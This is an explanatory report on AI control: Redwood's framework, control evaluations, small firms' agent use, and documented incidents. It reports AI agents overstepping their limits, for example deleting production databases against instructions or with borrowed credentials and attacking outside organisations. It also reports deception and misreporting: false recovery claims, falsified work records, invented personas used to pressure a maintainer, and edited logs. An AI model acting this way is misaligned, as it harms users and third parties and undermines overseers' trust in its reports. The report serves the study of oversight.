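# Do small teams need AI control, and does packaged control create false assurance?

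## What is AI control, and whom was it designed for?

AI control is a set of measures meant to keep an AI system's actions safe even if the system is trying to cause harm. Researchers usually contrast it with alignment, the effort to build systems that do not want to cause harm. AXRP's *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), a podcast interview with two of the idea's originators, uses the extreme case of an AI taking over the world, which an aligned AI would not want to do and a controlled AI could not do even if it tried. Shlegeris and Greenblatt work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose researchers coined the term in December 2023.

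AI control is meant to guard against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers and users do not want while appearing to cooperate. The founding argument is *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a Redwood Research essay by Shlegeris and Greenblatt that Redwood's *Reading List* dates to May 2024. It treats alignment and control as two lines of defence, so that a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both fail. The chance of such a catastrophe is the chance that the model is scheming multiplied by the chance that a scheming model gets past the safeguards. If, for illustration, each chance were one in ten, the chance of catastrophe would be one in a hundred, and halving either would halve the result.

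Alignment research tries to make scheming less likely. That likelihood is hard to measure, because a model may behave well in tests just to pass them. But whether a model can get past a given set of safeguards depends on its ability, which testers have ways to measure. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of the second annual AI control conference, still counts this measurability as the most valuable thing about control.

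Employers face a similar problem. The Redwood essay points out that a company that takes security seriously tries to stay secure even if some employees are dishonest, because guaranteeing that every employee is honest is too hard. Shlegeris (2025), in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, told security specialists that asking job candidates whether they are spies accomplishes little, since a spy will say no. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) likens testing a model before release to a background check, which is worth doing but does not replace other precautions once the person has started work.

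The comparison between AIs and human employees is imperfect. Shlegeris told the podcast 80,000 Hours that probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a second employee who reviews a sensitive action is very likely honest. Copies of one model are more likely to be all scheming or all loyal, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. In other ways, AIs are easier to control. Human spies can meet their handlers after work, whereas a developer can see all of its model's inputs and outputs. The developer can also run far more sting operations on the model than a person would tolerate.

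AI control combines monitoring a model's actions with limiting what it can access, and a person reviews the most suspicious actions. Redwood counts catching a model scheming as a success, because a company with proof of scheming is far more likely to shut the system down.

### Assuming the worst

To test whether safeguards would stop a scheming model, researchers need a model that behaves like one. In what Redwood calls a control evaluation, a red team (people who play the attacker) looks for the most damaging strategies a suspect model could follow, trains the model to carry them out, and estimates how often they would succeed. Evaluators judge the model by the worst it could do, not by its good behavior elsewhere, because it may be hiding its aims.

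Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, which Shlegeris posted in January 2025, lists the assumptions behind this kind of test. Testers assume that the model consistently tries to subvert the safety measures, and that it plans well without leaving any trace of its planning that a human could read. They also assume that all its copies follow one coordinated strategy, that it knows exactly which safeguards are in use and a good deal about the work it will receive, and that it can misbehave at a precisely chosen rate, such as once in ten thousand tasks. They measure how well it carries out an attack instead of assuming that it has unlimited skill.

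Shlegeris does not think that these assumptions cover most of the danger. He thinks the earliest catastrophic risk could plausibly come from models that are not competent or coherent enough to fit them. He adopted them anyway, partly because each is plausible and a safeguard that holds when all are true will also hold when some are false. They also make tests cleaner. Researchers have no good way to measure how well a model coordinates with its copies or plans in secret, and a developer who could argue that its model is bad at these things could more easily build a flawed safety case, deliberately or by accident. Cryptographers similarly design systems on the assumption that the enemy already knows how they work.

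By the time he wrote the post, he had become less enthusiastic about these assumptions. Their main appeal had been that pessimistic tests produce safety arguments outsiders can check, but he no longer thought it very likely that AI companies would make such arguments or that strong regulation would force them to. If AI surpassing human abilities arrives within five years, he wrote, it is more likely than not that no leading company will be following a plan that clear evidence shows to keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. He made a similar point in looser terms to 80,000 Hours, saying that people in the field could list about forty measures, none of which seems very hard, that would together remove most of the problem. But he had drastically lowered his estimate of how many of those measures companies have the time or desire to adopt.

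Another complaint was technical. Tests that assume a perfect adversary undervalue easily implemented measures that would work well against an imperfect one, and Shlegeris thought only about half of control research should keep to the worst case. He also regretted using one word for both the broad aim of limiting the damage a scheming model could do and the narrow, worst-case style of test. Buyers of safety software have reason to distinguish the two, since a product can serve the broad aim without having undergone a worst-case test.

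### An idea addressed to AI labs

None of these doubts concerns small firms, because the argument was about AI labs. The Redwood essay says in its opening lines that "AI labs should ensure that powerful AIs are controlled". Its examples of an unacceptable outcome are a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, or hacking the lab's data centre. The benefit it hopes to protect would also go to a lab, which could use powerful but suspect AI to speed up research that makes later AI safer. The essay says that evaluating control takes "competent well-resourced people with strong buy-in" from the lab whose model it is, and that companies that want control will have to treat it as a core priority. One Redwood collaborator, who co-wrote a paper with the UK AI Security Institute on how a developer might argue that its safeguards suffice, found even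 this too optimistic. The collaborator's first takeaway, in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, is that control evaluations proved "way more complicated than I expected".

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* gives priority to threats inside the AI developer's own operations. It ranks copies of a model running unmonitored in the developer's data centre first, followed by sabotage of safety research and other important work. Terrorism and the hacking of outside parties come last, and the post says they may be very easy to prevent. It ranks threats by their contribution to existential risk, so a hack could rank low and still be serious for its victim. Still, the ranking shows why little of this work fits a company that accesses a model over the internet, since such a company holds no weights for the model to steal and is not training the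 model's successor.

The Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) also argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. It excludes small, specialised systems, including commercial off-the-shelf products, because they are less likely in most cases to pose severe risks. This should only partly reassure small firms, because the judgement rests on limited capabilities and narrow use, and a three-person firm can rent a model that is neither small nor specialised.

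CSET comes closest to asking who else might need control. In an explainer published after the Trump administration endorsed "AI control systems" in its AI Action Plan, CSET says that control matters most where an AI pursuing unwanted goals could cause severe harm. It names AI companies' internal research as the immediate case, and national security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure as candidates to follow. It also says that advanced levels of control will become feasible for deployers other than AI companies only with more work. This admission is more credible because one of the explainer's authors also worked on Redwood's research and so has reason to want the methods to spread. CSET's test is severity of harm rather than company size, so a small company that runs software for a hospital might meet it, while a large one that uses AI to draft advertisements might not.

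Since then the labs have begun to do some of what Redwood asked for. CSET found no papers on control among the research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. At the 200-person conference in April 2026, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic described control measures already in use at their companies. OpenAI reported that it monitors the traffic of its internal coding agents and has found other kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, with substantial access to the company's staff and systems. One measure in the same account is available to ordinary customers. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, now has a mode in which a model decides whether to allow each action, so the user doesn't have to approve every command.

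Views on how urgent AI control is have had to change. In February 2025 Shlegeris said that then-current models would do no real damage even if they were scheming as hard as they could, and speakers at the 2026 conference nearly all agreed that most of the risk still lay ahead. Four months after that conference, METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days. Agents have now worked together against the wishes of the people who run them. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists the investigation first among its highlighted work. However, the agents in that case belonged to a frontier developer, and the page still describes Redwood's subject as powerful AIs that act against "their developers and human institutions broadly".

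### The position of a small team

Such developers are providers, meaning they develop a model and sell or release it. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or business. In this report, a small team is a deployer of up to about fifty people, with no AI safety staff, that builds on other developers' models. It may deploy an agent, which is an AI system that answers questions and also takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending email.

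In the employment comparison, a small team hires through an agency. The provider trained the worker and ran the background check, and the team decides only which keys to hand over. The team may also be unable to supervise the worker as control research expects, because many deployers cannot observe or interrupt the relevant parts of a system they do not own, as *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) notes.

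Shlegeris's own experience shows how such an arrangement can go wrong even when the AI is not scheming. He had written a simple agent for his personal use and asked it to work out how to connect to another computer. It connected, then did several things he had not asked for, and eventually reinstalled the operating system, after which the computer would not start. The first version of the agent had required his approval for each command, but he removed that step because approving one harmless command after another defeated the purpose of having an agent. If the head of the organisation that coined "AI control" was unwilling to keep approving every command, a busy start-up probably will be too, which makes software that promises to do the checking appealing.

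Packaged control is software that monitors, filters or limits an AI system's actions and that a team can install with little adaptation. It fits awkwardly with Redwood's idea of control, because a control evaluation tests a particular model under the plan for training and deploying it, and the result holds for that combination. A vendor can ship the software to a new customer, but a test result from somewhere else is much weaker evidence about the customer's own agent.

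This raises two separate questions. The first is whether small teams face the risk that control addresses, which depends on whether the models they rent might work against them and how much harm those models could do with the access they have. The second is whether packaged control raises a team's confidence more than it improves the team's safety. If so, it creates false assurance, which is confidence in a system's safety beyond what the evidence supports.

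Whether small teams need AI control and whether packaged control gives them false assurance are separate questions. A team whose model would never scheme can still suffer from false assurance if installing the package leads it to give an error-prone agent unrestricted access to its customers' accounts. A team in real danger might install a package that removes a tenth of the risk and believe that it has removed nine-tenths. It would be safer than before, but would badly underestimate the remaining risk.

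In Redwood's founding essay, Shlegeris and Greenblatt wrote that if a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may have failed. Those numbers are their guess, and they apply even to careful work by experts with a lab's full cooperation. A small team that installs a package and never tests it on its own agent has no estimate to adjust.

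## What do small teams use AI for, and what has gone wrong?

About one in six small firms in the European Union uses AI, and about one in five in the United States. The American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the round that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of firms reported doing so, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 32% among those with 100 to 249, and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Since December, use had grown among firms with 20 or more employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. Dror Poleg's personal dashboard, *AI adoption by firm size*, follows the same survey to 9 August 2026 and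 shows a similar pattern, with use rising from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

Older American figures are not comparable because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails.

In the EU, 20.0% of businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat data in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide* gives the European Commission's breakdown by size, with AI used by 17.0% of small enterprises (10 to 49 people), 30.4% of medium ones and 55.0% of large ones. Eurostat's figures leave out enterprises with fewer than ten people, such as a three-person start-up, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption*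 (2026). The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, reports almost the same gap for 2025, with 17.4% of small firms and 52.0% of large firms using AI.

Most of this use seems to be modest. The most common uses among EU businesses are analysing written text (about 12% of companies), generating images, video or audio (10%), and generating text, speech or code (9%). In the United States, 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on a supplement to the Census survey. A separate OECD survey of small and medium firms, summarised in Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*, classed 76% of those using AI as "novices" who rely on basic tools for isolated functions. The survey reached its 2,018 respondents through online platforms, and they were more digitally advanced than most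 small firms, so the true share of novices may be higher.

In an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, 42% of small, medium and mid-sized firms said they use AI or "algorithmic management" software, and most of those called their use limited and experimental. They described only 2% of decisions as fully automated, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*.

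These surveys are good evidence that most small firms are not running autonomous agents, but they are not very informative about the firms that are. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to tidy up a newsletter and one whose agent issues refunds could both answer "yes", and the adoption rates don't distinguish between them.

### What agents do in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of working agents. It draws on 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, collected between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot with real users, though far fewer people answered some questions.

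These agents have limited autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Among the 31 who said how they evaluate their agent's work, 74% relied on people to judge it and 52% used a second model as a grader. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a grader also had people review output. In two of these teams, experts reviewed the answers the grader scored with low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

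To limit what their agents could do, 16 of the 20 teams interviewed set out the sequence of tasks in advance and let the agent work within it. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in running software and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. Three teams ran agents in a copy of the real environment. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could sometimes get around them.

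Read-only access reduces the damage an agent can do but does not eliminate it. In the survey, 69% of systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. An agent that can read such data and also send messages can leak it. The interviewed teams said they prioritized the quality of the work over security and relied on these design limits to keep their systems secure.

The results may not apply to small teams. Pan and colleagues began with large technology companies in their professional network, then advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, through an online course and on social media. Very small firms that set up an agent informally are unlikely to have answered. Teams whose agents failed early are also mostly missing, because the researchers wanted to learn from successful deployments. They do not split their main results by company size. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin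 of error of about 12 percentage points. They ask readers to treat the numbers as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

A larger, slightly newer data set avoids some of these problems but has others. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or looking up a record. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

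That last figure is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so a support agent that answers by email takes an irreversible action with every reply. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a single job can involve hundreds of small reversible edits, which lowers the average. The classifier also assessed each call in isolation, so it could have missed a person who checks the work later, or counted one whose oversight is only nominal.

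Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, partly because nobody can approve every step of a job with hundreds of steps.

### Who checks the work

Anthropic has better data on Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but an interruption shows only that someone was watching at that moment. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical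 context and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much.

Users may not check much before approving a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned a better test, an experiment that replaced one request per session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

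The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they were probably more careless than a founder reviewing a command that would run on the company's database. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. But the decline over a session fits Shlegeris's decision to drop the approval step from his home-made agent.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Since August 2026, new sessions on the individual and Team plans have used the automated check by default, while Enterprise administrators had extra time to review the change. A small team on the Team plan that never changed its settings may therefore have moved from human approval to a classifier without anyone deciding to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems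 themselves.

Meanwhile, agents are acquiring more powerful tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. It separated tools that let an agent read or reason about information from those that let it act, such as by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

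Stein measured use by downloads, which do not show who installed a tool or whether an agent ever called it, and the data exclude private tools. Software-related tools made up 90% of use, so the shift may be weak evidence about a small accountancy practice. But it suggests that the tight limits on agents that Pan and colleagues found in 2025 may already be loosening, at least among programmers.

### Whether the work is bounded

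Many of the tasks small teams give AI are bounded, and arguments that these teams don't need AI control often start from that fact. But a system with a bounded task can still have broad access. Safety depends on exposure, the amount of harm a system could do with the access and autonomy it has. Exposure differs greatly across four common uses.

A model that drafts text for a person to edit has almost no ability to act on its own. Its drafts can be wrong or libellous, and a hurried editor may miss the error, but nothing goes out until a person sends it. If the model has no tools, even one with harmful goals could act on them only through the text it writes.

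When an AI system answers customers from a fixed set of documents, nobody checks its answers before customers see them. The main risk is that it gives a wrong answer and the company has to deal with the consequences. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, a start-up that makes a coding tool, told users that a subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed, and some customers cancelled before the company corrected the mistake. The bot needed no special access to cause this. The harm it could do was still limited, but that limit disappears if the company later lets the same bot look up accounts or issue refunds.

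Writing code that a person reviews is equally contained if the agent can only propose changes, but coding agents usually do more than that. To test its work, an agent runs commands, often on a developer's own computer, where it may find passwords and access keys left over from other jobs. The reviewer sees the code the agent submits, but not necessarily everything it did to produce that code. So a team may believe it is in this safer category when its agent can already do most of what a developer can.

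The fourth use is acting with live credentials, where the possible harm depends on what the credentials allow more than on the assigned task. An agent told to update a customer's address could delete the whole customer database if its key permits that.

### Six incidents

Stein observes that the underlying model determines how likely an agent is to misbehave, but the agent's tools determine whether the misbehaviour does any damage. The incidents below happened at companies and projects that used AI in ordinary work, not in the AI companies' own research or testing, so they do not include cases such as the Hugging Face attack.

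The best-known incident took place in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

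The agent disregarded an instruction, but that instruction was the only thing protecting the data. The agent may have made its false statement about recovery to hide the damage, or because it was wrong about how Replit's software worked. Lemkin's account is not enough to tell which.

The second case happened in early 2026, when Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, let Claude Code manage his cloud infrastructure while he moved another website. The agent had incomplete records of what was running, and it issued a command that deleted the course platform's database, which held about two and a half years of student work, and its automatic backups. Nobody had forbidden the deletion. Amazon, the hosting provider, restored the data about a day later. Grigorev blamed his own reliance on the agent.

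PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, had a similar loss in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent working on a test system ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database. The company had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave control over much more. The deletion also erased the backups, which were stored in the same place, though the hosting company later recovered the data. By Crane's account, the agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands, which makes the case similar to Lemkin's in that respect.

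The next incident involved prompt injection, in which a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Cline, a start-up whose coding agent runs on other developers' models, used an AI bot to sort bug reports that anyone could submit. In February 2026 a security researcher warned that a malicious report could make the bot act against the project. Days later an outsider, who appears to have exploited the same weakness, published an unauthorised version of Cline's software that installed another, unrelated agent on users' machines. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

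In the last two cases, a supplier was at fault. Drift, an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites, connects to the software where they keep customer records. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift's owner, Salesloft, to copy these records from more than 700 organisations, by Google's estimate. The victims included large security companies, so having a security department did not guarantee safety. A month later, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial tool that let agents send email, had begun copying every message to an outside address after 15 harmless versions. The 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, had a similar origin.

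| Main cause | Incident | Access | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model disregarded an instruction | SaaStr, July 2025 | Live database, including the power to delete it | About 2,400 records, later recovered |
| Excess permission | DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Cloud infrastructure, including backups | Two and a half years of course data, recovered in about a day |
| Excess permission | PocketOS, April 2026 | A key that controlled the hosting account | Production database and backups, later recovered |
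| Prompt injection | Cline, February 2026 | A route to the project's publishing credentials | Control of one release, with about 4,000 downloads |
| Compromised supplier | Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customer records | Data from more than 700 organisations |
| Malicious supplier | postmark-mcp, September 2025 | All email sent through the tool | Copies of messages, number unknown |

Sorting the six cases by main cause involves some judgement, because excess permission contributed to at least four of them. The email tool is the clearest exception. It had to see the company's email in order to send it, so its access was no broader than its job required. All six cases can be explained without a scheming model, and in the two supplier cases the model did nothing wrong.

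### What incident reports miss

These six cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how often agents fail or which cause is most common. Lemkin had a large following and was already posting about his experiment when the database disappeared, and Crane went public with his complaint. Security firms have a commercial reason to publicise the attacks they find, while a founder who loses a week's orders to an agent and doesn't want customers to find out leaves no public record.

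Anthropic's records suggest that many failures never become news. In May and June 2026, the company used a model to regrade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among those with the automated check, 2.4% did. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because these sessions had been flagged as suspicious.

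Studies of everyday supervision could fill part of the gap, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI systems in real settings. Most experiments so far have used artificial checking tasks.

The public record is weakest on covert harm, which is what AI control is meant to stop. An owner would notice a missing database within minutes, but would see nothing to report if an agent slightly weakened the security of the code it wrote or passed on a little confidential data during normal work. If there were 1,000 incidents of each kind, and one in ten of the obvious ones but only one in a thousand of the covert ones became public, the record would contain 100 obvious failures and one covert failure. The absence of scheming from reported incidents at small companies is therefore only weak evidence that it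 does not happen there.

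## Could a model bought from a provider be scheming against its customers?

A model bought from a provider could be scheming against its customers, but none of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 shows one doing so. The incidents show models attacking outsiders, experimenting with falsified records and deceiving strangers to finish a task. Most of this happened in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but some of the models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are also sold to customers. The testers could read the models' reasoning and rerun the models under changed conditions, so they learned more about motive than a small team could from its own records.

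### Four explanations for one act

Suppose a small firm's bookkeeping agent sends the client list to an outside address. It may have made an error, such as mistaking the address for the accountant's. It may have overreached, which means exceeding its authority to do the assigned task, perhaps by uploading the list to a free spreadsheet-cleaning service. An outsider may have caused the transfer by hiding an instruction in an invoice. Or the agent may be scheming, in which case it sent the list for a purpose unrelated to bookkeeping and left the transfer out of its report. The firm's logs could look the same in all four cases.

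To tell these apart, an investigator can change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes. An error should disappear once the agent has the right information. Overreach should serve the task in some way and become more common as the task gets harder. An act induced by an outsider should stop when the investigator reruns the agent without the outsider's text. A scheming model would sometimes misbehave in ways that did nothing for its task, behave better when it expected someone to be watching, and hide what it had done. No single sign is decisive, because an agent that merely took a forbidden shortcut may hide it too.

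Anthropic investigated its own models in four ways. Its researchers read the reasoning a model wrote as it worked, and cut off the record of its work at chosen points to question it. They looked for mismatches between the model's words and its internal activity, and they edited the record and reran the model from the edited point. Each method has weaknesses. Written reasoning can leave things out, and the model's answers changed with the wording of the question. Reruns don't depend on the model's honesty, but they can't perfectly reproduce the original situation.

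### Agents that attacked outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking exercises, when agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. The agents ran without the instructions, classifiers and automatic reviews that OpenAI applies for customers. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but did not affect OpenAI customers' data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

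The most independent account of the agents' motive is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could pass exercises they could not solve. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation, since 93% of the exercises the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

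So overreach explains most of the attack, but some of the behaviour was closer to scheming. Agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their task. Many researched how to falsify the records of their own work, because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers. The falsifications METR found were all small, and appeared in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

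The agents covertly did something OpenAI did not want and tried to look as if they had followed the rules. They differ from the schemers that control researchers worry about because their goal was a passing mark, and the investigators reported no plan that went beyond the test. A customer might not care much about that difference, because a log falsified to pass an automatic check misleads the person who relies on it, whatever the agent's goal was.

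METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment for the assessment and stand by their conclusions.

Anthropic's experience shows how easily a first explanation of a model's motives can be wrong. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into three organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside firm. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that customers get.

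Opus 4.7 took several hundred rows from a real company's database. Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 outside systems, then used a security company's credentials to enter that company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic at first blamed the set-up more than the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

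Anthropic changed its mind after a deeper review and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The review also found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The most troubling evidence is about Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet at only about 1% of its reasoning steps.

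Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from publishing the software as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

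Error does not explain this case well, because an honestly mistaken model should have corrected itself when it saw the evidence. Scheming doesn't fit well either, because Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to conceal what the model had done. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise, which is some evidence for scheming. The difference is modest and has other possible explanations, but a model that says less when it expects its operators to read the answer is harder to trust. Anthropic has a stake in how people judge its models, but it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

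AISI's *Incident Report* describes the clearest case of models deceiving people. In July 2026 the institute ran seven models on simulated networks, 122 times in total. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, apparently in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

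In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI concluded that the agent's deception was a by-product of trying to complete its exercise. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

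The instructions were partly at fault. Some wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, although agents also overreached in runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI notes in its account of the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. A small team is unlikely to write more careful instructions than a government testing institute, but its agent will usually have a much easier and less aggressive task.

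### From tests to products

These were hacking tests run without customer safeguards, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how a bookkeeping agent would behave. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal set-up. That is reassuring, but OpenAI made the measurement itself, and it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic at first wrote that its commercial safeguards would have blocked everything. It later found through testing that its hacking classifiers would have blocked all three of the original incidents, while the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two. A classifier designed to detect hacking may not stop an agent that oversteps while paying invoices.

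GPT-6.1 Astra is more directly relevant to customers, because OpenAI had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. OpenAI shelved the release after its own tests. The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authority without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The press accounts rest largely on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. They mention no victims of this model and do not specify which customer safeguards were on.

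They also don't establish a motive. A model may misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did, wants to appear to have finished, or is hiding something. OpenAI plans to look for the cause. One clue, in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, is that the model had become better at completing tasks instead of stopping early. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets obstacles, and Jain said that it is difficult to encourage this while keeping the agent within its permitted scope. If so, a provider could make overreach worse by giving customers the persistence they want.

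OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that testing can keep an unsafe model off the market. But testers disagree about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. OpenAI reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks on simulated outsiders in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued after testers told it the targets were out of scope.

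GPT-6 Astra is also unusually good at recognising tests, and OpenAI finds it harder to monitor than earlier models, Transformer reports. This makes both results harder to interpret. A model that recognises a test might behave well to pass it, or might attack a target because it recognises the target as fake. A scheming model would have the strongest reason to pass, so OpenAI's favourable result is weaker evidence against scheming than against ordinary carelessness.

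There is less evidence about covert misbehaviour towards ordinary users. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Those users had reason to complain, but it is unclear whether the agents were working for them at the time, or why the agents posted the images. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to keep systematic records and investigate the motives behind the worst incidents. Such records would be more useful here than user complaints, because users seldom notice covert harm.

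### How much the label matters

Some people who work on control think customers don't need to know whether a model is scheming. In *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*, Jai Dhyani said that the models of 2025 were not scheming. He founded Luthien, a non-profit that built free control software, because he thought the faults models already had were similar in structure to scheming. A model that invents facts, ignores instructions or lies to its user is heading for an outcome the user does not want, and software placed between the model and the world can intervene. Companies could use such software immediately, and the experience would help when scheming models arrived.

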